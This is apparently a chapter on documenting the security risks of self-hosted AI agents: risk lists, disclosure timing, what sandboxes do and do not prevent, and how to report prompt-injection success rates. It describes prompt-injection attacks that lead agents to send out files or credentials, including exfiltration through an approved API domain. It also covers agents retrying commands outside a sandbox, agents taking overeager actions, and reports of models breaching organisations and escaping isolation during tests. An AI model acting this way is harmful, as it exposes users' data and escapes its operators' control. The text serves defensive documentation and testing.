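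Entries 2 and 5 have no protection. Their cells should stay empty, because a developer who fills them with something like "user awareness" makes an open risk look partly controlled.

The developer lacks much of this information but can publish the conditions, consequences, protections and suggested actions for each supported arrangement. The operator then adds local facts, names an owner and sets a date. Some work must stay with the developer, because an operator given responsibility for it could not act. For example, some labels can only be improved by a programmer.

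### What NIST and ISO ask for

NIST wrote its guide mainly for US federal agencies, though other organisations may choose to use it. Its template for attacks has 13 columns, including the attacker's capability and intent, the weaknesses involved, and how likely the attack is to be attempted and to succeed. A separate template covers accidents and failures, so the deleted drawings in entry 3 would go there. Neither template has columns for an owner, an operator's action or a review date. NIST covers the response to a risk in a different publication, but in this guide it tells organisations to monitor conditions and update the assessment when they change.

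The results go mainly to decision makers inside the organisation. That makes sense for an agency assessing its own systems, but a self-hosted agent's developer and operator usually belong to different organisations. If the developer kept the assessment internal, the people who bear the risk would not see it.

Medical devices also put people other than the maker at risk. ISO 14971, *Medical devices* (2019), requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels. The process covers data and systems security, and ISO notes that people can apply it to other products. The 2019 edition merges its disclosure requirements into one, which applies after the manufacturer has judged the overall residual risk acceptable.

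Overall risk needs its own judgement because several small risks may add up to a large one, according to *Overall residual risk and the new ISO 14971* from BSI, Britain's standards body. One protection may also have to control two risks at once. If the total is too high, a medical device's manufacturer can add protections, change the device, restrict its intended use, or abandon it. If the manufacturer goes ahead, the documents that come with the device must tell users about the significant residual risks, so that they can choose a different one. Whether an agent's total risk is acceptable for public access is a separate decision.

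BSI also separates disclosing a risk from giving safety instructions. A disclosure describes harm that can still occur, such as reddened skin after radiation therapy. An instruction explains how the user can avoid harm, and BSI counts it as a protective measure. Agent documentation often contains instructions without disclosures. The office manager can follow the advice "Keep passwords out of the project folder" without learning that an outsider's email could make the agent send the folder's contents elsewhere. An operator who doesn't know the reason for a rule is more likely to break it when it's inconvenient. The entries above therefore list the consequence and the operator action in separate fields.

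An agent developer can adopt ISO's duty to inform users and its judgement of overall risk, along with NIST's reasoned likelihood over a stated period. ISO's process also supports the last field. BSI's *ISO 14971:2019 Risk Management for Medical Devices* (2019) recommends reviews at set intervals, with extra reviews when new risks emerge or when incident rates or the state of the art change. Changing an agent's model should trigger a review even if the rest of the code stays the same, because the new model may respond differently to the same planted text.

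### How much to publish

A developer who worries that the list will help attackers can leave out any detail that doesn't help an operator recognise the condition or take the action. Entry 1, for example, gives attackers very little, since the idea of planting instructions in an email is already well known and the entry doesn't include wording that works or identify a line of code to target. The office manager, however, may be learning about the risk for the first time.

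The objection is much stronger for the office's completed list, which shows that the agent can read the quotes, that known recipients need no approval and that the office manager can't review plug-in code. A dishonest contractor could use all of this. The developer should publish the general entries, and the office should share its completed copy only with the staff who need it.

The list may also alarm users and drive them to a competitor that publishes nothing. Some probably will leave, and for a practice whose clients forbid sharing documents with a model provider, leaving may be the right choice. For others, the developer can reduce needless alarm by ordering the entries by consequence and likelihood and giving an action for each. The commercial disadvantage is harder to remove, but buyers can help by asking every vendor for a list and not treating its absence as a sign of safety.

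Lists can also turn into boilerplate. If a developer adds an entry after every complaint and a lawyer broadens the wording, the list can fill with vague warnings that users skip. BSI's description of the ISO duty helps somewhat because it covers only significant residual risks. The developer can also test each entry by asking whether an operator would do anything differently after reading it. If not, the developer should clarify the condition, improve the recommended action, or delete the entry. A named owner also helps, because that person has to explain why an entry hasn't changed since the previous model.

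Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately and withholds the details for an agreed period while the developer prepares a fix. But a known design limit, such as the model's ability to ignore the label on outside text, follows from how the software works, and the developer has no fix to release. Keeping it secret would not give anyone time to repair it, so the developer should publish it straight away.

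Now suppose a researcher privately reports that version 4.2 sometimes sends email to new recipients without approval. The developer can fix this in version 4.3 and has good reason to withhold the details until then. But the published list still presents approval as a working protection, and the developer now knows that it can fail. A temporary notice can correct this without explaining the flaw:

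> You can't rely on approval for new email recipients until version 4.3 is available. If your agent reads mail from outside your organisation, we recommend turning off its outgoing email.

The notice tells attackers which feature to examine, so the developer has to weigh that risk against the benefit of letting operators protect themselves. The notice is usually worth publishing if operators can take a useful step, as they can here. Otherwise, the developer has a better case for staying silent until the fix is ready, unless attackers are already using the flaw. The developer publishes an advisory once version 4.3 is out, but should leave the notice up for a while because operators won't all update at once.

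Developers can misuse both categories by calling a repairable flaw a design limit to avoid fixing it, or by hiding a design limit for months as a flaw "under investigation". Asking which release will contain the fix exposes both misuses. A developer who can name the release has a reason to withhold the details until it ships. Otherwise, the risk belongs on the public list, labeled as an unfixed flaw if a programmer could repair it without removing the feature.

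## Describing what a sandbox does and does not prevent

Some design limits that belong on a public risk list come from the sandbox itself. A reader can't tell what they are from the word "sandboxed", because developers use it for four different mechanisms and an agent may run only some of its tools inside the sandbox.

### Four kinds of boundary

The mechanisms differ mainly in how they treat the kernel. The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls files, memory and network connections. To open a file, a program must send the kernel a request, known as a system call, which the kernel carries out or rejects.

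A process sandbox runs the agent's commands as ordinary programs on the host but tells the kernel which of their requests to refuse. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses Seatbelt for this on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. The commands start quickly, but every permitted request still goes to the host's kernel, where a flaw could let a program escape. gVisor, an open-source isolation project, describes such a program as "only one system call away from host compromise". You also can't tell what a sandbox blocks just from knowing which tool it uses. Bubblewrap's maintainers call it a toolkit for building sandboxes, with no specific security policy of its own, so one agent could use it to hide the whole home folder while another leaves every file readable.

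A container gives a group of programs their own view of files, processes and the network. Those programs can't see most of the host, except for folders the operator mounts (makes available inside the container). A container can hold the whole agent, not only its shell commands. It still shares the host's kernel, and developers can make mistakes in the code around the container, as some of OpenClaw's advisories showed.

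gVisor puts a second kernel between the program and the host. This kernel, the Sentry, runs in user space, meaning that the host treats it as an ordinary program. If a program inside asks for its own process number, the Sentry looks it up in its own table, and the host's kernel never receives the request. The Sentry sometimes does need the host, but it then makes its own call from a restricted set. An attacker would have to break both kernels to get out, and they share no code. The cost is that programs can't use any kernel feature that gVisor hasn't rebuilt.

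A virtual machine runs a complete operating system, with its own kernel, on virtual hardware. A program called a hypervisor controls what passes between the virtual machine and the host. According to Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*, a dedicated virtual machine gives the strongest separation. gVisor's documentation also describes virtual machines as the gold standard, but says they use more memory and are less efficient. According to gVisor's *Security Model*, a virtual machine's security depends largely on how much of the host's software it exposes, so virtualization hardware alone doesn't make a system safer.

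| Type | What enforces the boundary | What the host still shares | Strongest truthful sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | The host's kernel, following a policy for chosen programs | The kernel, and every file the policy doesn't block | "The operating system stops these commands from changing files outside the listed folders, barring a flaw in its kernel" |
| Container | The host's kernel, which gives the programs a separate view of the machine | The kernel and any mounted folders | "Programs in the container can reach only the host files we mount, barring a flaw in the kernel or the container software" |
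| User-space kernel | A second kernel, plus the host kernel's limits on it | The processor, mounted folders and a restricted set of kernel functions | "A program that attacks the host through system calls has to get past two kernels" |
| Virtual machine | The hypervisor and the processor | The processor, the hypervisor and any shared folders | "Code inside runs on its own kernel and reaches the host only through the hypervisor and the connections we set up" |

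These sentences all assume a correct setup, and none of them rules out data leaving the sandbox. A process sandbox that can read one folder and has no network protects the operator's letters better than a virtual machine with her whole home folder mounted and an open network connection. The same product can also give very different protection depending on how someone starts it. gVisor's command for quick trials lets the program inside read the host's entire file system, while gVisor used through Docker exposes only the folders in the configuration.

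In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, as Anadolu Agency reported that month. The same month, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a security test broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, according to an August report by METR, which evaluates AI models.

gVisor is unusually clear about what its boundary leaves out. It doesn't protect against attacks that exploit the design of the processor, or against flaws in the software that starts the container. If an attacker takes over the program inside, he gets everything the operator has let that program reach. gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting* also sets out which findings break the claim. A flaw in the Sentry alone is a notable bug but not an escape, because the host's kernel still stands in the way. Reading host files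 that should be hidden does count, and so does opening an outside connection when networking is off. A researcher can test against that.

### Six questions for every sandbox claim

The type of boundary therefore settles only part of what an operator needs to know. A sandbox claim should answer six questions:

- Which of the agent's tools run inside?
- What can they read?
- What can they change?
- Where can they send data?
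- Who can switch the sandbox off or make an exception?
- What happens if it fails to start?

The question about tools comes up because developers often sandbox the shell but leave other parts on the host. According to OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*, tools run inside the sandbox when the operator turns it on, but the Gateway and any tools the operator has explicitly exempted run outside it. Reading and changing files need separate answers because a sandbox can stop a misled agent from damaging a file but still let it copy the contents.

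The operator may not be the only one who can switch the sandbox off. OpenClaw has an "elevated" setting that lets commands leave the ordinary sandbox, though it can't override a sandbox that a user's role requires. In Claude Code, the model can ask to retry a failed command outside the sandbox. Anthropic lets users forbid these retries, but before version 2.1.285, anyone who wrote a project's settings file could permit them again. An organisation can also give its developers a ready-made container, but Claude Code doesn't require one, and Anthropic calls the arrangement a convention rather than an enforcement boundary.

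Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work, at first ran entirely inside a virtual machine. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, any failure during the machine's startup made Cowork unusable. Anthropic then moved the agent's main program onto the host, so that it could still respond and help fix the problem, but kept code execution inside the virtual machine. It also moved out local MCP servers, which are programs that connect an agent to other tools and data. After these changes, the statement "Cowork runs in a virtual machine" was true only of the code that Cowork executes.

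A sandbox can also start with the wrong settings. Anthropic's sandbox runtime is a separate program that encloses all of Claude Code. If its usual settings file is missing, it still starts, but blocks the network and allows writing to very few folders. This is safe, but Anthropic warns operators that a clean start does not prove their settings loaded. OpenClaw has a command that prints the sandbox mode and folder access in effect.

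### Claude Code's sandboxing page in May 2026

Anthropic introduced the Claude Code sandbox on October 20, 2025, mainly to reduce interruptions. Claude Code had been asking users to approve most commands, and Anthropic worried that they would stop reading the requests. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reported that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use. Claims about the sandbox therefore need to be worded more accurately, because users who let sandboxed commands run automatically no longer see each one beforehand. Anthropic wrote there that even a successful prompt injection would be "fully isolated".

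Anthropic's *Sandboxing* documentation page, as it stood on May 26, 2026, stated that if an attacker manipulated Claude Code through prompt injection, "the sandbox ensures your system remains secure". In a list of protections below that sentence, Anthropic wrote that Claude Code could not send data to attacker-controlled servers or contact any domain the user had not allowed.

Further down, under "Security Limitations", Anthropic withdrew much of this. The network filter allows or blocks a connection based on the destination name the program gives it, and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic. Anthropic warned that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can let data out, and that code in the sandbox may be able to reach hosts outside the allowed list. Both warnings contradict the promise about attackers' servers.

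The promise about the whole system was also inaccurate. The sandbox covered shell commands and the programs they start, but Claude's built-in tools for reading, editing and writing files followed permission rules instead. When Claude controlled the screen, it worked on the user's actual desktop. If the sandbox couldn't start, for example because a Linux package was missing, Claude Code by default showed a warning and ran the commands unsandboxed, so a user who missed the warning could be unprotected without knowing it.

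Anthropic also wrote on the page that the file restrictions applied to all programs started by commands, "not just Claude's file tools". This could mislead even a careful reader, because it implies that the file tools are inside the sandbox, while a later passage says they are outside it.

The sandbox was weakest at limiting what commands could read. The launch post said file isolation ensured that Claude could only "access or modify specific directories", but by default sandboxed commands could read the entire computer except certain denied directories. They could therefore read a user's login keys, and if Claude was misled into running a command that sent those keys elsewhere, only the network filter could stop it.

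To its credit, Anthropic published all these limits on the same page as the promises, so a patient reader could have combined them. But she would have had to realise that the limits in one section overrode the promises in another, and the promises were worded absolutely, with no hint that she should keep reading.

### What changed between versions

When Anthropic first published the page in October 2025, it had the same absolute statements and a shorter list of limits. By May, Anthropic had added several exceptions but had not changed the statements they contradicted.

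| Question | October 2025 | May 26, 2026 | Current page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall promise | The system "remains secure" | The same | Lower risk, but not complete isolation |
| Which tools run inside? | Shell commands; no mention that file tools run outside | Shell commands; file tools and screen control run outside | Shell commands only, stated in the opening paragraph |
| What can they read? | The whole computer, except denied folders | The same | The same, with a warning that this includes credential files |
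| What can they change? | The working folder, and others with permission | The same | The working folder, a temporary folder and any the user adds, except certain protected files |
| Where can data go? | Approved domains, with a warning about leaks and ways past the filter | The same, with more detail | The same warning; one permission mode allows unlisted domains by default |
| Who can make exceptions? | The user | The user, including for retries outside the sandbox | Depends on the permission mode and rules |
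| What if it can't start? | No mention | Warns and runs commands unsandboxed | Runs commands unsandboxed |

Anthropic had removed the absolute sentences by June 2. The version of *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* from that date says that sandboxing "reduces risk but is not a complete isolation boundary". It also warns that commands can still read credential files by default and will inherit any credentials stored in the environment they start from.

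On the current page, Anthropic also states that the file tools, MCP servers and hooks (commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set points) run outside the sandbox. It gives users a short series of commands for checking that the sandbox works. These changes improve the description more than the default behaviour. Claude Code still runs commands unsandboxed when the sandbox can't start, unless someone changes a setting.

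The fuller page is also harder to follow. Whether a command can leave the sandbox without a prompt depends on the permission mode, the user's rules and settings that an administrator may have locked. For example, a rule that allows a command also approves retrying it outside the sandbox. When the answer gets this complicated, a developer might consider simplifying the product, since better wording can only partly help.

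Other projects can avoid the mismatch of May 2026 by searching their documents for sentences that each new exception makes false. They should include launch posts and product pages, which people may still read long after the manual has changed.

### Rewriting the absolute sentences

The promise that the system remains secure could have read like this in May:

While the sandbox is running, the operating system blocks Claude's shell commands from changing files outside your project folder, even if an attacker's text has misled Claude. Folders you add and commands you exempt are exceptions. The sandbox doesn't cover Claude's own file tools or protect the project folder. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code warns you and runs commands without it, unless you change a setting.

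The revised claim replaces "your system" with files outside one folder, because commands could still change the project inside it. It replaces "ensures" with a description of what is blocked and what blocks it, on the condition that the sandbox is running. The revision still mentions the attacker because that part of the original promise was largely true. Anthropic explains in the later versions that the operating system enforces the boundary on the running process regardless of which commands the model runs, so a developer can say this without exaggerating.

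The promise about attackers' servers needs more repair:

A filter checks the name of each site that a sandboxed command tries to reach and asks you before allowing a new one. It doesn't read encrypted traffic, so data can leave through a site you have allowed, and a hostile program may get past the filter. By default, the sandbox also lets commands read most files on your computer, including login keys.

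The sentence about which files commands can read belongs here because the user has to decide which sites to allow. Allowing a site is riskier if commands can read her login keys than if they can read only one project's files.

A full bounded claim would also give the version number and the test results. Careful wording doesn't help if the code behaves differently from its description, as happened with Anthropic's sandbox software (CVE-2025-66479).

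### When data leaves through an approved destination

A boundary can also work as its developer describes and still fail to protect the user's files. Cowork's virtual machine has its own kernel and can access only the folder the user selects and a settings folder. Its network filter allowed connections only to approved domains. These included the address of Anthropic's API, the interface programs use to access its models, because Cowork can't work without it.

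In May, Anthropic described a third party's finding that files in the user's folder could leave through this approved address and reach an attacker's account. The virtual machine's isolation did not fail. Anthropic wrote, "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated."

The filter checked which domain Cowork was contacting, but one domain can offer several functions. Anthropic's API answers prompts and stores files for anyone with an account. When Anthropic approved the API's domain, it allowed both functions, for the user's account and for everyone else's. Anthropic concluded that developers should treat an allowed domain as a "capability grant", because the agent can use every function it can reach there.

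The same thing could happen in the architecture practice from the earlier example. Suppose the office manager allows a file-sharing site so that the agent can download a surveyor's drawings. The site also lets users upload files, create public links and invite strangers. A filter that checks only the domain can't distinguish a download from an upload. It also can't distinguish the practice's account from a contractor's, so a rule that lets the agent back up files to the practice's account also lets it leak them to the contractor's.

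A promise that data can go only to approved sites is therefore much weaker than it sounds. When answering the question about traffic, the developer should list the functions and accounts the agent may use on each site. If the developer can't restrict them, the developer should state that anything the agent can read may be sent out through any approved site. The office manager can then decide to keep the site blocked and have a colleague download the drawings by hand.

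Anthropic narrowed the virtual machine's access to its API with a filter that passes only requests carrying that machine's own session credential. It could do this because it knew the service and controlled the credential. A developer who wants the same control over arbitrary websites needs a filter that reads encrypted traffic and determines what each request does, and users would have to trust that filter with everything passing through it.

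If the network limit fails, the model may offer little protection. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic employee unknowingly gave Claude Code an attacker's instructions, and Claude sent out credentials in 24 of 25 repeated attempts. Anthropic noted that the model had nothing unusual to detect because the instructions came from the user herself, and concluded that only limits on files and network traffic would have stopped the attack.

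Anthropic also found that the hypervisor, gVisor and similar established components had been dependable across its products, while the network filter it built itself had failed. That is one company's experience, but it suggests a problem with security claims that lead with the best-known component. "Runs in a virtual machine" describes the part least likely to fail, and a buyer would learn more from a sentence about the filter.

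A company may also want to know what isolation hides from its own security staff. Businesses evaluating Cowork found that their monitoring software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators export event logs afterwards but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

### The case for simple wording

Some developers will object that most people won't read four sentences about a sandbox. Anthropic's usage data partly support this. Users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and Anthropic found that they paid less attention to each prompt as the number grew. That rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests may deserve approval. But people who skim a prompt that interrupts their work will probably skim the documentation too.

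There is also a safety argument for describing the sandbox in one confident sentence. Both Claude Code and OpenClaw leave the sandbox off by default. If a user reads a list of exceptions and decides the sandbox isn't worth the trouble, she loses real protection. A blunter promise might get more people to turn it on. Long lists also tend to mix unlikely risks, such as flaws in the processor, with likely ones, such as a leak through an approved site, and a reader without technical training can't easily tell them apart.

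If people read only one sentence, it has to be true by itself. A user who has read only that her system "remains secure" may let the agent run commands without checking them and keep her passwords where it can read them. She is the reader most likely to skip the caveats, and the absolute wording misleads her most, because a technical reader would at least know to look for exceptions.

A bounded claim can be short. On the current page, Anthropic states one in six words: "The sandbox covers shell commands only". OpenClaw tells users that its sandbox is "not a perfect security boundary" but limits access to files and processes when the model does something foolish. That is short and sounds honest, but an operator can't tell from "not perfect" which access remains, and it is hard to imagine a failure that would prove the claim false. *Choose a sandbox environment* warns that any approach that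 allows network traffic can still leak data the agent can read. This is more useful because an operator can check whether her setup allows network traffic and what the agent can read.

Detail can also earn trust. In *How we contain Claude across products*, a blog post about Anthropic's article of the same name, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) complained that sandboxing products are rarely documented thoroughly, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them. He called Anthropic's account "fantastic", although much of it described things that had gone wrong. Willison is an expert, and an office manager might react differently, so the first sentence she sees should include the main exception.

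For Claude Code, that sentence could be:

> Limits what shell commands can change. Other tools run outside it, and data can leave through sites you allow.

This statement has 19 words, as many as the sentence in which Anthropic promised that the system would remain secure. It covers the two exceptions most likely to matter, and the full page covers the rarer ones.

The developer can still encourage people to use the sandbox by saying "We recommend turning it on," which is short and persuasive and doesn't promise anything false. To find out whether the exceptions put people off, the developer could show wordings with and without them to different groups and compare how many people in each group turn the sandbox on. If far fewer do so when the exceptions are listed, the developer can make the sandbox easier to set up or turn it on by default.

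## Reporting defences that work only some of the time

A working sandbox blocks every attempt to change a file outside the permitted folder. Other defences lower the chance of harm without ruling it out. These include training the model to ignore planted instructions, adding classifiers (programs, often smaller models, that label text or actions as safe or suspicious), and having a person approve risky steps.

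The architecture practice needs a figure for such defences because entry 1 of its risk list does not include how often an instruction hidden in an email would succeed. A published percentage can help only if the practice knows how the testers got it.

### Why these defences set no fixed limit

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older flaw in which attackers type database commands into a form field. Programmers can fix SQL injection by passing the field's contents to the database separately from the command, so that the database never runs what an attacker types.

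A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token (a word or part of one) from all the text so far. Training can make the model more likely to follow the operator, but doesn't guarantee that it will. Anthropic likewise writes that defences in the model influence what an agent tends to do but don't limit what it could do.

Classifiers have a similar weakness. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* says that a small classifier can miss a disguised instruction that the main model still understands, while an equally powerful one makes every request slower and more expensive. It describes classifiers as, at best, a safety net for known attacks. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) adds that the most effective real attacks now resemble the tricks people use on each other. Detecting such an attack is as hard as detecting a lie, and the necessary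 context is often missing.

Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier to approve or block the agent's actions. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that it catches about 83% of "overeager" actions, in which the agent goes beyond what the user asked for. That figure doesn't measure resistance to attackers. Auto mode also blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. If an agent issued 10,000 commands, 100 of them overeager, auto mode would stop about 83 of those, let about 17 through and block about 40 harmless commands. A developer who reports only the 83% leaves out the harm that overeager actions can still cause and the interruptions to harmless work.

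Human approval becomes a weaker defence as the number of requests grows. Anthropic noticed this "approval fatigue" within weeks of Claude Code's launch. Experienced users let actions run automatically about twice as often as new users did, but they also interrupted the agent more often. Supervising an agent this way works only if the user notices when it goes off course.

The 93% approval rate for permission prompts doesn't measure how many harmful requests users caught. A developer could measure that by including known harmful requests in a test and counting how many the participants refuse. The report should also describe the participants. Anthropic relied on user approval in Claude Code because the typical user is a programmer who can read commands, and it doesn't expect office workers to be able to do so.

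### From one attempt to a hundred

In the same May article, Anthropic reported results for Claude Opus 4.7 on a prompt injection benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. Attacks succeeded roughly 0.1% of the time on one attempt, and 5 to 6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. An adaptive attacker uses the result of each attempt to improve the next.

A short calculation connects the two kinds of figure. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds, so that it fails with a chance of 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent and *p* stays the same, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

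1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* = 0.1% and *n* = 100, this gives 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. Anthropic's figure is lower, but rounding could explain the whole gap. A true rate of 0.055% would round to 0.1% and give 5.4% after 100 attempts.

Dependence between attempts could also explain it. A model that has resisted 50 attacks in one test situation may be unusually hard to mislead there, so the next attack is less likely to succeed than the average attack. Results for an older model show this more clearly. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. The formula predicts 38% after ten and 99% after 100, and rounding can't account for a difference that large.

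An attacker would get nearly the same figures with a 7.5% chance of success per attempt in 63% of the situations and no chance in the rest. The average success rate would then be 4.7% after one attempt, 34% after ten and 63% after 100. The real pattern is surely messier, but this example shows why an average may not apply to a particular operator. If her mailbox resembled the vulnerable situations, at least one of 100 attempts would almost certainly succeed.

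Adaptation has the opposite effect, because later attempts can be better than the first. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack its own browser agent. The model tested each attack in a simulator and revised it based on the agent's response. It found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports, and that a test replaying a fixed list of old attacks would miss.

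The number of attempts also depends on whether a developer counts those one operator receives or all those an attacker makes. One office may receive only a few malicious emails a year, but an attacker can write to 10,000 offices. If each email has a 0.1% chance of succeeding, the attacker should expect about ten successes, so a rate that seems negligible to each operator may still make the attack worthwhile.

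An attacker may do better still if he finds one text that works reliably. In the Anthropic exercise, Claude sent out credentials in 24 of 25 runs of the same prompt. That is a success rate of 96%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 80% to 99.9%. Because the testers tried only one prompt, these figures describe how reliably it worked on that setup and don't show that 96% of such prompts would work.

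### When every attack fails

When an agent resists every attack in a test, its developer can report only an upper limit on the attack success rate, not a rate of zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no successful attacks in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper limit of roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. If no attack succeeds in 300 trials, the true rate could therefore still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. To support a claim of less than 0.1%, the developer would need about 3,000 trials without a successful attack.

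The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios. By the rule of three, this result is consistent with a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3%, assuming the scenarios were independent. That limit applies only to attacks like those in the test, and the results can't show how well a new kind of attack would work.

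### What a success rate has to specify

Published figures for Claude models vary widely depending on the test. The table includes results for Opus 4.6 that VentureBeat reported from Anthropic's documentation, and results for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 that Schneier (2026) quoted in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. "IPI" is a second Gray Swan benchmark.

| Model | Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Source |
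|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Coding, no added safeguards | 0% | 0% across 200 | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% by the 200th | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.7 | Agent Red Teaming benchmark | About 0.1% | 5–6% after 100 | Anthropic |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacker, no added safeguards | 7.03% | Not listed | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.8 | IPI benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | Schneier |
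| Opus 5 | IPI benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | Schneier |

The measured attack success rate depends heavily on the attack set. Opus 4.8 has one single-attempt rate of 0.5% and another about 14 times as high, and a developer could truthfully quote either. Comparing figures from different benchmarks can also mislead. Opus 4.7 reached 5 to 6% after 100 attempts and Opus 4.8 reached 5.5% within 15, but the two models faced different tests, so these figures don't establish a sharp decline in security.

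A claim should therefore name the attack set and the kind of task, such as reading email or operating a graphical interface. It should also state the number of attempts, whether the attacker could adapt, and whether the product's safeguards were on. The safeguards reduced the attack success rate for Opus 4.8 in coding from 7.03% to 2.09%, and the final rate for Opus 4.6 in the graphical interface from 78.6% to 57.1%.

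The model version is a particular problem for self-hosted agents because the operator often chooses the model. On the IPI benchmark, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, ten times the rate for Opus 5. An operator who switches to a cheaper model from the same company may also lose protection. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026), Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's leading models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use, but did worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on a separate Gray Swan benchmark. OpenClaw advises against weaker models for agents that use tools or read untrusted content. A developer can publish a rate for each model it has tested and state that the others are untested.

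The claim needs a date because models and attacks change. By late September 2026, Anthropic had released three newer Opus models since the one in its May article. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the latest, Opus 5.5, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection evaluation in the document. An old figure may therefore understate how well a current model is protected, or overstate how well the old model is protected if attackers have since found better methods.

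### Six agents and 205 test cases

Tests of a model leave out much of the agent around it. In *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested OpenClaw and five commercial products based on it: AutoClaw, QClaw, KimiClaw, MaxClaw and ArkClaw. They wrote 205 test cases in 13 categories, drawing on ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attackers' tactics. The categories follow an attack from gathering information to destroying data. The evaluation produced more than 1,200 rounds of interaction, or very roughly one per case for each of the six systems.

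The table gives the number of cases in which the attack succeeded, overall and in three of the categories. Wang and colleagues tested OpenClaw with two models.

| Agent and model | All 205 cases | Exploring the system (29) | Obtaining credentials (14) | Sending data out (15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 mini | 40 (19.5%) | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenClaw with Kimi K2.5 | 50 (24.4%) | 14 | 4 | 3 |
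| KimiClaw with Kimi K2.5 | 84 (41.0%) | 20 | 2 | 0 |
| QClaw with Claude Sonnet 4 | 113 (55.1%) | 24 | 12 | 12 |
| AutoClaw with GLM-4.6V | 102 (49.8%) | 22 | 8 | 2 |
| ArkClaw | 61 (29.8%) | 22 | 3 | 2 |
| MaxClaw | 33 (16.1%) | 14 | 1 | 0 |

The comparison between OpenClaw and KimiClaw is the most informative because both used Kimi K2.5. KimiClaw failed 34 more cases, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance. Wang and colleagues attribute it to the framework (the software around the model), which in KimiClaw has more extensive tool use and looser controls while the agent runs. A developer therefore can't report a model's published rate as the agent's rate. KimiClaw was better at preventing leaks of credentials and data, though, so neither agent did better in every category.

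Changing the model inside OpenClaw made a difference of only ten cases overall, which could be chance. The results can't be used to rank the commercial products' frameworks, because the products also used different models. QClaw's poor result might come from its framework, its model (Claude Sonnet 4) or the combination of the two.

"Success" also covers very different outcomes. Of OpenClaw's 40 successes with GPT-5.4 mini, 26 were in the two information-gathering categories, where many cases involved ordinary diagnostic work that an operator might well want her agent to do, such as reading network settings. Many of the cases were direct instructions, so they measured how readily the agent carries out a risky request more than how well it resists text hidden in an invoice. The overall rate therefore can't fill the gap in the practice's entry 1.

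The categories are also small, with 10 to 29 cases each. Wang and colleagues say KimiClaw has an effective barrier against data theft because all 15 attempts failed. An exact calculation, which is better than the rule of three for so few trials, allows a true success rate for these attacks of up to about 18%.

### Whether developers can eliminate prompt injection

Official and company statements since late 2025 mostly agree that defences can't fully stop prompt injection. David C wrote on December 8, 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated the way SQL injection can be. He told organisations to treat it as a residual risk and to beware of products that claim to "stop" it. He added that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

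Two weeks later, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compared it to scams against people. In March 2026, OpenAI concluded that filtering inputs was not enough and that developers should limit the damage when manipulation succeeds. Anthropic wrote in May that protection built into the model would never be 100% effective. These companies sell agents, so they have little commercial reason to exaggerate the problem.

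The more optimistic view comes from system design. Its supporters use ordinary code to decide what the agent may do after it has read untrusted text, so they don't rely on the model to recognise an attack. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes Microsoft's FIDES, which uses information flow control to "deterministically prevent" indirect prompt injection. Information flow control labels data and enforces rules about where it may go and what it may influence. For example, a rule could forbid the architecture practice's agent to send any files after reading an outsider's email, and the rule would hold even if the email had completely fooled the model.

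The two views conflict less than they seem to, because the pessimistic statements are about whether text can mislead the model, whereas a design like FIDES limits what a misled model can do. David C himself recommends such safeguards. Their guarantees are limited by the rules and labels they use. The rule about sending files wouldn't stop the agent from writing a false summary of a quote, and it wouldn't help if an employee pasted in an attacker's instructions and the system labelled them as trusted.

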